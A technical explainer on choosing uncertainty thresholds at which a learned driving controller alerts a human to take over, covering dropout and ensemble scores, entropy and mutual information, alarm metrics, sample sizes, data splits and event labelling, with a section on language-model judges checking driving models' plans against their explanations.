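# Calibrating uncertainty thresholds that hand control from a learned driving controller to a human

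## What the threshold decides

A learned driving controller is a neural network that maps sensor input to steering, speed or a planned path. With each decision, it can also produce an uncertainty score, a number that should rise when the network's output is less certain. When the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold, the car can raise an alarm to call for a human. Calibrating the threshold means choosing that value using recorded drives, before anyone relies on it.

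*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives a simple case in which a camera-based steering network trained only on images of highways receives an image of a dirt track. The network still returns a steering angle, because it can't return anything else, and nothing in the angle shows that it is a guess. A good uncertainty score would rise, but someone must have decided beforehand how high it has to rise before the car interrupts the person in the driver's seat.

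The dirt track is a thought experiment, but simulator studies have tested similar situations. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained copies of DAVE-2, a small steering network from NVIDIA, on more than 32,000 images from sunny simulated tracks. They then computed uncertainty scores for simulated drives through rain, fog, snow and darkness, and for sunny drives by networks they had deliberately damaged. The drives included 265 failures, which they tried to predict from the scores.

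### From camera to driver

The controller turns each camera image into a steering command and sends it to the wheels, however high the uncertainty. The system also computes an uncertainty score from the same image. In the simulator that Michelmore and colleagues used, about six images arrived each second. The network processed each one 128 times with random units switched off, and the spread of the 128 outputs became the score. The system then compares scores with the threshold, either image by image or after pooling several. Grewal and colleagues pool them by keeping only the highest score in each short window of driving, so one spike is enough to trigger an alarm. A person then has to notice the alarm, look up, understand the road and steer.

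Each link uses up some of the lead time, the interval between the alarm and the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. The simulated car in the study by Grewal and colleagues travels at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second, so an alarm three seconds before it leaves the road comes about 40 metres before that point. Researchers who used the same simulator earlier assumed three seconds was enough, but whether it is enough for a real driver depends on reaction times, which are discussed later.

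A car can also respond to uncertainty without handing control to a human. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, mention slowing down as an alternative to returning control to the user. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe an NVIDIA design that runs a learned driver beside a conventional rule-based one and switches to the rule-based one when confidence drops. Such a car needs a threshold too, but its false alarms have different consequences, because repeated needless alarms generally change how people respond but not how backup software does.

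### Who answers the alarm

The usual terms for the human's role come from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), two of which matter most here.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. UN/ECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers approval of these systems, keeps the driver responsible throughout and expects them to monitor the road and the system permanently. The driver should therefore already be looking at whatever caused the alarm when it comes. The regulation also warns that a better system encourages drivers to trust it more and supervise it less, and that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot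 directly assess whether the driver's mind is wandering. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects to hands-off driving, arguing that people supervise capable machines badly.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car performs the whole driving task while the feature is on, and the person has no duty to watch the road. According to SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this "fallback-ready user" must be receptive to a request to intervene and respond to it in a timely manner. The user may well be looking at a screen when the request comes, since UN Regulation 157 on Level 3 lane keeping (in Lexploria's text) requires the car to suspend displays the driver was using for other activities as soon as it demands a handover.

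In supervised testing, a trained safety driver rides in a car whose makers may be aiming for a higher level of automation. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin began this way in June 2025, with the safety driver in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that remote operators could also intervene. A safety driver should watch the whole time and step in without waiting for an alarm.

These differences change the consequences of a missed event. An event is a stretch of driving in which a human should have been in control, and it is missed if the alarm never comes or comes too late to use. At Level 2 and in testing, a person is expected to be watching as a second line of defence. At Level 3 there may be nobody watching. But SAE defines a person's role by what the design expects, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who ignores the road under adaptive cruise control still counts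 as the driver. Setting a Level 2 threshold based on the expected role therefore assumes that the driver is attentive, when they may not be. Adding an alarm does not turn a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car, since Level 3 requires the car to perform the whole driving task.

BMW and Mercedes have both recently pulled back from Level 3. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW, citing weak demand, does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, though development continues. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, reports that Mercedes is also leaving Level 3 for the time being. Meanwhile, several manufacturers plan to sell learned controllers that drive a whole urban trip under supervision, a category that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++". One of the drafters of the SAE standard told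 SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that no "Level 2-Plus" exists. That view is the useful one for the alarm, because the driver remains a Level 2 driver however much the car does. A threshold for a new consumer car will now more often have to suit that driver than a fallback-ready user.

### Two reasons for a high score

On the dirt track, the uncertainty comes from too little training data. Many different networks would fit the highway images about equally well but give different outputs on a surface that none of those images showed. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data from similar surfaces reduces it.

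Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, and further data of the same kind does not remove it. Glare on a lens is one source. For ambiguity, Michelmore and colleagues offer an obstacle in the middle of the road. The controller gives equal probability to steering left and steering right, and if it then outputs the average of the two, it aims straight at the obstacle. Suppose the human drivers in the training set passed such obstacles on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Another thousand drives would leave the split where it was. (A controller with very few obstacle drives behind it might show the same split out of ignorance, so the two sources are not always easy to tell apart from outside.)

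Whether a handover helps depends on the source of the uncertainty. A person who takes over on a dirt track has knowledge that the network lacks. In dense fog, the person may see no more than the camera does, and slowing down may be the better response. The source also affects where the threshold can be set. A score that combines uncertainty from the network's lack of knowledge with uncertainty inherent in the scene will rise at every fork where either branch is reasonable. The threshold must be high enough to avoid an alarm at each fork, but then the score may not cross it on an unfamiliar road. This is one reason to prefer mutual information, which measures only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between plausible versions of the network, over predictive entropy, which measures the total.

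### Two meanings of "calibrate"

For Michelmore and colleagues, calibrating thresholds means choosing cut-off values that separate safe from unsafe decisions acceptably well. Elsewhere in machine learning, calibration usually means making probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when a network gives decisions an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are right.

An alarm needs a score that ranks dangerous moments above ordinary ones, which is a separate property from calibration. Doubling every score and the threshold leaves the alarms unchanged, so a score can work well without being a probability. A monitor that assigns every stretch of road a 5% chance of trouble is perfectly calibrated if trouble occurs in 5% of them, but it is useless as an alarm because no threshold can separate identical scores. Calibrated probabilities help when someone wants to weigh expected losses,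 but a supplier's statement that a network is "well calibrated" does not show that its alarms are good.

### Counting the outcomes

An evaluator can test an alarm rule by splitting held-out drives into short stretches and using a stated definition to decide whether each one contains an event. Each stretch then has one of four outcomes. A stretch with an event is a true positive if the alarm went off in time and a false negative if it didn't. A stretch without an event is a false positive, or false alarm, if the alarm went off and a true negative if it didn't.

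The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 stretches of ten seconds each, 50 of them events, under two thresholds on the same score.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a timely alarm | 45 | 35 |
| Missed events | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| No event, no alarm | 855 | 931 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.65 |
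| F3 score | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of events that drew a timely alarm, which was 45 of 50 under the lower threshold. The false positive rate is the share of eventless stretches that drew an alarm, here 95 of 950. An hour of eventless driving contains 360 such stretches, so a rate of 0.10 means about 36 false alarms per hour. Precision is the share of alarms with an event behind them, here 45 of 140. Unlike the other two rates, it depends on how common events are. With ten times as much eventless driving at the same threshold, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, but precision would drop from 0.32 to under 0.05. Precision measured on a test set full of failures is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary commute.

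The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across the whole range of the score. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen eventless stretch, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On 200 images they had hand-labelled as safe or unsafe, Michelmore and colleagues found an area of 0.64 for the variance of one network's steering angle and 0.77 for the mutual information of another network. The area is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, but it also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that sound an alarm in half of all ordinary driving.

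The F3 score combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F3 = (10 × precision × recall) / (9 × precision + recall)

In terms of true positives (TP), missed events (FN) and false alarms (FP), F3 is 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP), so a missed event weighs nine times as much as a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues chose this measure because a missed failure is far worse than a needless warning. In the table, F3 is higher at the lower threshold, whereas F1, which weighs both errors equally, is higher at the higher threshold (0.67 against 0.47). The choice of measure therefore partly determines which threshold is selected.

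Two monitors with nearly the same F3 score can also behave so differently that drivers would easily tell them apart. Averaged over the benchmarks of Grewal and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated passes with random units switched off, reached an F3 of 76% with 92% recall and 37% precision. SelfOracle, an older monitor that flags camera images that a second network reconstructs badly, reached an F3 of 75% with 79% recall and 60% precision.

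Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same things. Michelmore and colleagues based the curves just described on single images, while Grewal and colleagues counted windows of driving before each failure and measured false positives on sunny drives without failures.

### Missed events that a lower threshold cannot catch

Sometimes the score rises before an event but stays under the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught that event, but it would also raise false alarms whenever the score reached that level in ordinary driving. It would make many late alarms earlier too, since a rising score would cross it sooner. In moderate rain, fog and snow, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of 50 separately trained networks had a recall of 100% at one and two seconds before the failure, but only 70% at three seconds. For the remaining 30%, the score crossed the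 threshold only later. A lower threshold might have caught some of these failures a second earlier, if their scores had already begun to rise.

In other events the network is wrong but confident, and the score never rises. Michelmore and colleagues point out that the ordinary output probabilities of a classification network, computed in a single pass, can stay high on inputs far from the training data, so they do not use them as a score. Better scores also fail. If every network in an ensemble has learned the same mistake, the networks agree and the score stays low. A score may also measure something the failure does not affect. SelfOracle's score depends only on the camera image. Its recall averaged 95% in extreme weather, where the images look strange, and 57% for the deliberately damaged networks, which failed on familiar sunny roads. The 50-network ensemble, whose score comes from the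 steering networks themselves, had 93% recall on the same failures.

Anyone with the recordings can tell the two apart by comparing the score before each missed event with the scores from nominal driving, meaning driving in the conditions the controller was built for. In the invented table, the lower threshold catches 10 of the 15 missed events and adds 76 false alarms, which some designers would accept. Suppose the scores before the other 5 events are no higher than the median for eventless driving. Catching them would then require a threshold that sounds an alarm in at least half of the 950 eventless stretches, which no driver would tolerate. Addressing those 5 events would require a different score or a controller with better training data.

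## Computing the uncertainty score

The usual way to check whether a steering angle is well supported is to compare the network's output with the outputs of other networks that fit the same data about as well. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two ways to get those networks, and the same formulas then turn their outputs into a score.

### Getting several answers to one image

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on in the car, so every pass runs through a slightly different network. The Bayesian justification is that training with dropout approximates learning a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of one best setting, and each pass approximates one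 draw from that distribution.

For every camera image, the software goes through four steps:

1. It copies the image T times and runs the copies through the network as one batch, switching off a fresh random set of units for each copy.
2. It records the T outputs, which are either steering angles or lists of probabilities over classes of steering angle.
3. It picks an action, such as the mean angle or the class that comes top in most passes.
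4. It computes the score from the spread of the T outputs.

Michelmore and colleagues (2018) applied 5% dropout after every layer except the first and last. One network predicted the steering angle as a number, and the car used the mean of 128 passes. The other divided the simulator's steering range, from −25 to +25 degrees, into 200 classes of a quarter of a degree each. For each image, it produced 128 rows of 200 probabilities, one row per pass.

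The choice of which layers use dropout affects what uncertainty the score can measure. In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues applied dropout only near the end of the network and tuned the rates during training, reaching values between 8% and 10%. The earlier layers, which extract features from the image, give identical results in every pass. This saves computation, but if those layers fail to detect something in an unfamiliar scene, it is missing from every pass, and the passes may agree as a result.

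In image-processing layers, neighbouring units carry much the same information, so switching off single units changes little. In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) instead switched off whole feature maps, each of which is the grid of responses that one filter produces across the image. They trained on more than seven hours of real driving in a converted Toyota Prius, and the models ran in real time on the car's own computer. The variance rose on tight turns, which were also rare in the training data. On a measure that penalises large errors paired with low uncertainty, switching off whole maps scored 1.74, compared with 2.67 for single units (lower is better).

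A deep ensemble replaces the random passes with separately trained networks. The builder trains the same design several times on the same drives, each time with different random starting weights and usually with the images in a different order. The trained networks tend to disagree most where the training data constrain them least, as on the dirt track. In the car, every network processes every image, and T in the formulas below becomes the number of networks. A small ensemble gives a coarse score. With five networks, for example, the share that agree on a class can change only in steps of 0.2.

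### Four formulas

For a network that outputs an angle, let y_t be the angle from pass t and ȳ the mean of all T angles. The predictive variance is the mean squared distance from ȳ:

Var = (1/T) × Σ_t (y_t − ȳ)²

Michelmore and colleagues add a constant for noise in the data, about 305 with their settings, while Amini and colleagues leave it out. The constant is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images rank highest, but anyone reusing a variance threshold needs to know which definition it is based on.

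For a network that outputs probabilities, let p_t(c) be the probability of class c in pass t, and p̄(c) its mean over all passes.

The variation ratio counts votes. If f is the number of passes in which the most popular class came top, then

Variation ratio = 1 − f/T

When 96 of 128 passes favour the same class, the ratio is 0.25. It ignores how narrowly a class won within each pass.

Predictive entropy measures how widely the averaged probabilities spread over the classes:

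H = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which it reaches when all classes are equally likely.

Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that each pass already shows by itself:

I = H − (1/T) × Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_c p_t(c) ln p_t(c)

H_t is the entropy of a single pass, so what remains is the disagreement between passes.

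### A two-class example

Suppose the only classes are "left" and "right", and the system makes just two passes.

| | Passes disagree | Passes agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1, left / right | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Pass 2, left / right | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Average, left / right | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the single passes | 0.325 | 0.693 |
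| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |

The averages are identical, so predictive entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, in both columns. An entropy threshold of 0.6 would raise an alarm in both cases, while a mutual information threshold of 0.3 would raise one only where the passes disagree.

Typically, the predictions differ on the dirt track and all give 0.5/0.5 at a familiar fork. Mutual information is zero at such forks, which spares the driver needless alarms but makes it the wrong choice as the only score if an even split can itself be dangerous.

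The variation ratio is less predictable. It is 0.5 when the two passes predict different classes, but when each pass gives the two classes equal probability, it depends on how the software breaks ties. Small fluctuations in the probabilities can also change it substantially. Passes of 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 give a ratio of 0.5, although their mutual information is only 0.0002.

None of these three scores accounts for the distance between classes. In a network with quarter-degree classes, an even spread over ten neighbouring classes has an entropy of 2.30, although the steering angles differ by a harmless two degrees or slightly more. An even split between hard left and hard right is more dangerous but has a lower entropy, 0.69.

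### Decision confidence

Michelmore and colleagues propose a score that does use distance, which they call real-time decision confidence. It is the probability that a network drawn at random from the plausible ones would steer within a set distance, ε, of the action the car has chosen. The system estimates it as a share:

Decision confidence ≈ (number of sampled networks that steer within ε of the chosen action) / n

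Here n is the number of networks sampled. The alarm goes off when decision confidence falls below a limit. If the chosen action is the most common class and ε is smaller than the width of one class, decision confidence equals 1 minus the variation ratio.

For the obstacle in the middle of the road, suppose 64 of 128 sampled networks steer 10 degrees left and the other 64 steer 10 degrees right. The mean is zero, which sends the car straight at the obstacle. With ε at 2 degrees, decision confidence in that action is 0, because none of the networks would steer within 2 degrees of it. If the car follows the most popular class instead, it steers to one side. That action may be perfectly safe, but its confidence is only 0.5 because half the networks would have steered the other way.

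The score can fail to reveal an error when the averaging happens during training. A network trained to minimise squared error on drives that pass obstacles equally often on each side learns to output the average. Every sampled network may then steer towards the obstacle, with a variance near 0 and a decision confidence near 1. A network that outputs probabilities over classes can represent both sides, which is one reason to prefer it.

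Michelmore and colleagues set two limits on confidence. Below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator. Below 0.6, it brakes and tells the operator to take control. If confidence is above 0.7 but mutual information exceeds 0.45, the car only slows down.

These limits are useful only if the system can estimate the share accurately enough to tell them apart. A standard bound gives the number of samples to take:

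n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

where θ is the largest acceptable error in the share and γ is the acceptable probability of a larger one. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 / 0.005, or 737.8, so the system needs 738 passes. Turning the formula round for the 128 passes of the 2018 study gives an error of about 0.12. An estimate of 0.65 could then come from a true share anywhere between 0.53 and 0.77, which covers both limits.

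The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any true share. A binomial interval also uses the observed share and is usually narrower. If 83 of 128 passes fall within ε, the share is 0.65 and the 95% Wilson interval, a common binomial interval, runs from 0.56 to 0.73, which still covers both limits. At this share, about 350 passes would reduce the margin to 0.05, roughly half the number the bound requires. The difference is larger when the share is near 0 or 1. At a share of 0.95, the binomial margin with 128 passes is about 0.04.

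128 passes are enough to show that a confidence of 0.95 is well above 0.7, but too few to settle whether a confidence close to 0.7 is above or below it. Michelmore and colleagues note that sequential schemes, which use the results so far to determine whether more samples are needed, may need fewer. The advantage of a fixed number is that an engineer knows the computing load in advance.

The guarantee applies to one image at a time, so in a car that processes six images a second, a 5% chance of a larger error allows an average of 18 such errors a minute. It also covers only sampling error. If dropout produces a poor selection of plausible networks, running more passes will measure that selection more precisely without improving it.

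### Why a threshold cannot be copied

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues set an entropy threshold of 3.51 for their network with 200 classes. That corresponds to probability spread evenly over about 33 classes, or about eight degrees of steering. Their 2019 network divided steering values between −1 and 1 into steps of 0.1, which gives at most 21 classes. Its entropy can't exceed ln 21, or about 3.04, so the 2018 threshold would never trigger an alarm for that network.

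Dividing the entropy by its maximum allows the same threshold to trigger an alarm on both networks, but it doesn't make the alarms equivalent. *GroundControl* (2026), a study of navigation agents, uses an entropy baseline scaled in this way, so that it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of actions. On this scale, the threshold of 3.51 becomes 0.66. That value corresponds to an even spread over a sixth of the steering range with 200 classes and over more than a third of it with 21.

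Mutual information also can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of passes or networks, which is 1.61 for an ensemble of five. Michelmore and colleagues used mutual information thresholds of 0.612 in 2018 and 0.45 in 2019, for two networks based on the same NVIDIA design.

The dropout rate changes the scale directly. Consider one output that adds up many weighted inputs. Dropout at rate p switches off each input with probability p and commonly multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the output is then proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 0.053 at a rate of 5% and 1 at 50%. With identical weights, the second setting gives 19 times the variance. Amini and colleagues ran into the same dependence in a design without a fixed handover point, where the human's share of the steering grows in proportion to the variance. The constant of proportionality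 depends on the dropout rate. (They also quote the share of units kept, so their 0.9 means that 10% are off.)

Training affects the uncertainty score even when the network's design stays the same. Longer training often pushes output probabilities towards 0 and 1, which lowers the entropy of each pass, and training on more drives with tight bends should reduce disagreement there. A threshold therefore applies only to one trained network and one way of computing the score.

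### Scores for large driving models

Newer driving models are often too large to run many times on the same image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a short text giving the reasons for it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA from NVIDIA, and each run took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor. At that speed, 128 consecutive runs on a single image would take 17 to 32 minutes.

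Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, test whether the driving model's planned path carries out the manoeuvre stated in its text. A second AI model, the judge, reads both and scores them from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement). A score of 2 or less raises an alarm. Because the score measures only consistency, it can be high when the path and the text agree on the wrong manoeuvre.

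They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators found 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes were reliable. The researchers then tested the monitor on the 100 pairs with reliable texts. In 26 of these pairs, the path did not match the text.

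The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how the path was described. Given raw coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms on the other 74 pairs. In raw coordinates, a path that follows a bend in the road can look like a move to the side. When Yu and colleagues added each point's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map, the same judge caught 21 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms.

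Unsafe paths are harder to detect than mismatched ones. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the improved monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their texts, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. The detection rate of seven in nine is a rough estimate because it rests on so few cases.

This score also needs a threshold. When Yu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1, 77% to 88% of the improved monitor's alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. With a threshold of 4, every version caught at least 88% of mismatches, but fewer than half of the alarms were correct. Requiring two flagged plans in a row had a similar effect to lowering the threshold. In a test with a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, it raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 and reduced recall from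 0.88 to 0.60.

Speed is also a problem because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. Qwen3.5-4B took about 30 seconds per plan, and a larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took almost 4 seconds. Only Jev 1.14, a judge that returns probabilities for the five scores without writing any text, came close to the required rate, at about a tenth of a second per plan. It flagged 23 of the 26 mismatches but raised 22 false alarms. All these tests used recorded pairs, so no alarm affected the driving.

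Researchers disagree about how closely text and path are connected. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), inserting contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and rapid acceleration, barely changed the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 as long as the model had its camera images or the car's recent motion. Yu and colleagues cite another study, VLADriveBench, which found that the same model's reasoning does shape its actions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that the direction stated in the text does not reliably predict the side on which the path ends. Even if the text has no influence on the path, a mismatch can be a useful warning, provided that mismatches and unsafe paths tend to occur together. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of 26 mismatches had unsafe paths, compared with 2 of 74 matches. If the text has no influence,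 a match would be much weaker evidence that the path is right.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj raise an alarm if even one word of the driving model's explanation changes when the image is degraded. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of noise, fog or altered brightness. They counted an event when the planned path differed by more than 5 metres from the one for the clean image. Across all conditions, the alarm caught 65% of events with a false positive rate of 10%. Under the heaviest noise, the false positive rate was 27%. Their formula for the 5 metres combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so a constant offset of about 0.6 metres is enough to count as an event. The alarm also requires a clean copy of the image, which a car in fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead,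 but did not test this.

The amount of change in the text adds little information. Among the cases where the explanation changed, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, found a correlation of only −0.027 between the word overlap of the two texts and the difference between the paths. The wording does not help either, because the model used equally confident phrases, such as "since the lane ahead is clear", for clean and degraded images.

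Using the probability the model assigns to its own output takes less computation, since this is available after a single run. *UNCAP* (2025), on driving models that share information between cars, scores a written plan by the negative logarithm of its probability. This score grows with the length of the plan. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word plan scores 1.05 and a twenty-word plan scores 2.11, so a fixed threshold would penalise long plans unless the designer corrects for length. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines predictive entropy with a measure of how far the relevant parts of the image support the answer. It uses this score to separate right from wrong answers to questions about driving scenes, which is a different task from deciding when a human should steer.

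Research on robots offers other possible uncertainty scores. *SAFE* (2025) compares scores based on output probabilities, which need one run of the model, with the variance of several sampled actions. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) also uses the margin between the two most probable outputs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to a deep ensemble: it makes slightly altered copies of one trained model, gives each the same random starting noise, and averages the variance of their planned actions. This avoids training several large models, although every copy still has to run. Results on robots don't establish that any of these scores would work on the road.

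Some driving models can produce many paths in little extra time. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called EnDfuser, which refines random noise into a path. It processes the camera and laser data once, then refines 128 random starts in parallel. On a high-end graphics card it handles about 29 images a second, almost as fast as with a single start. The uncertainty score is the variance of the speeds that the 128 paths imply. Despite the word "ensemble" in the title, all the paths come from one network with fixed weights. They show the range of actions that are plausible given the network's training, and Wintel and colleagues say that the variance cannot separate ambiguity in the scene from lack of knowledge.

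In the CARLA simulator, EnDfuser used its score to brake the car, not to hand control to a human. The car braked whenever the variance exceeded 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres per second. In towns absent from the training data, this rule raised the average driving score from 76.4 to 78.1 and reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On longer routes with denser traffic, collisions also fell, but the driving score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. Driving scores varied by four to six points between repeated runs, more than either change in the score. Wintel and colleagues do not expect the fixed threshold to carry over to other settings.

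## Collecting held-out drives and labelling the events

Networks usually show less uncertainty on images from their own training set than on new ones. A threshold chosen on training drives would therefore be too low and raise too many alarms on the road. To avoid this, builders divide their recordings into three sets. They fit the controller on the training drives, choose the threshold on the calibration drives, and use the test drives once, to measure how well that threshold works.

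The calibration drives can't also serve as test drives, because the threshold that does best on them is partly fitted to the particular events they contain. Its recall and false alarm rate therefore look better there than they will on new drives. Comparing several scores or dropout rates on the same drives increases this bias.

### Splitting by drive, route and driver

Assigning single frames at random is the simplest way to split recordings, but it puts near copies of training images in the test set, so test scores are a poor guide to scores on a road the network has never seen. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues reserved a random 20% of their 24,496 images for testing, and labelled 200 of those. Their simulated car drove at about 15 miles per hour, so if they recorded at the simulator's usual six images a second, neighbouring images were about a metre apart. With a random 20% split, about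 96% of test images have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

Near copies also make the evidence look larger than it is. Statisticians use a standard approximation for samples that come in clusters:

Effective number of observations ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per drive, and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same drive, for instance in whether they set off the alarm. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then 10,000 frames from one drive are worth about 10 independent frames, while 10,000 spread evenly over 100 drives are worth about 917. A higher frame rate wouldn't help, because a single drive is never worth more than 1/ρ independent frames.

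Fleet logs also contain far more frames than events. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeover logs from production vehicles that a learned controller drove under human supervision in three Chinese cities. After filtering, the logs contained 4,011,830 frames and 11,162 takeovers, or about 359 frames per takeover.

Splitting the data by drive keeps neighbouring frames in the same set, but drives along the same road still share its bends and junctions, and drives by the same person share that person's habits. The choice of what to hold out depends on what will be new when the car is in use. Calibration drives for a shuttle on a fixed route can come from that route, while a car for sale needs calibration drives on roads and by drivers that do not appear in the training set.

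*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of people using driver assistance in their own cars, measured how much the choice of test drivers matters. Its metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and close to the share of positive cases for guessing. A model that predicted when drivers would switch the assistance on scored 0.454 on later drives by the people it was trained on, but only 0.236 on new people. The gap was smaller for predicting when drivers would take back control, with 0.532 on the same people and 0.479 on new people.

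### What each label leaves out

Someone also has to label the events, and one option is for a person to judge single frames. On each of their 200 images, Michelmore and colleagues drew a straight line from the car at the predicted steering angle, as long as the distance the car would travel in about three seconds. They called the angle unsafe if the line ended off the road. This produces labels without waiting for a crash, but it assumes that the car holds the same angle for three seconds. The network actually receives a new image several times a second and can correct the steering. Conversely, a series of small errors that each look safe can take the car off the road.

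People also disagree about labels. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had reviewers relabel 325 clips of real takeovers without seeing the first labels. The labels matched in 79.4% of clips. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. These labels only described what the car was doing, such as turning or changing lanes, and judging whether a human should have been in control is probably harder.

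A simulated crash is easier to identify. In a second experiment, Michelmore and colleagues let the network drive until it crashed, then labelled the scores from one to six seconds before impact as "crashed" and compared them with scores from ordinary driving. The time of impact is known exactly, but not the time when a human should have taken over, since the car may still have been driving well six seconds before the crash. This method also leaves out near misses. In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues assessed whole runs, calling a run safe only if the car stayed in a safe state throughout. This helps estimate how often a controller fails, but doesn't show when the alarm should have sounded.

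Lane departures are more common than crashes, but the number counted depends heavily on the distance chosen to define them. *SafetyNet* (2021), a study of a learned planner, counts the simulated car as off the road only when it is more than 10 metres from the centre line of its route, which is almost three lane widths. Wang and Zhou used an offset of 0.85 metres from the lane centre to select takeovers for safety review. Such measurements also need visible lane lines. Wang and Zhou had valid measurements for only 4,014 of 5,781 takeovers, and a camera-based controller may be most likely to fail where the lines are faint.

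In a simulator, an expert can run alongside the controller, and any moment when the two disagree can count as an event. The expert is often another program with information that the controller lacks, such as the exact positions of other vehicles. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, point out that disagreement isn't always dangerous, since the expert might pass an obstacle on the left and the controller on the right, both safely. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses more specific triggers, with the expert taking over for 2.5 seconds when a following, collision or restarting condition is met. Agreement with the expert doesn't guarantee safety either. When Zhong and colleagues simulated the expert's plans from moments before a collision, a "non-negligible fraction" still led to a collision.

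### Why drivers take over

Cars can automatically log takeovers on real roads, but many of these takeovers have nothing to do with controller error. Of the 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected from 364 drivers, 60% were for turns (4,192), lane changes (2,581), or stops at traffic lights, stop signs and the like (3,090). Some of these may still count as events. If a system can't handle red lights, a human should be in control at them, although an uncertainty score may be the wrong way to detect them.

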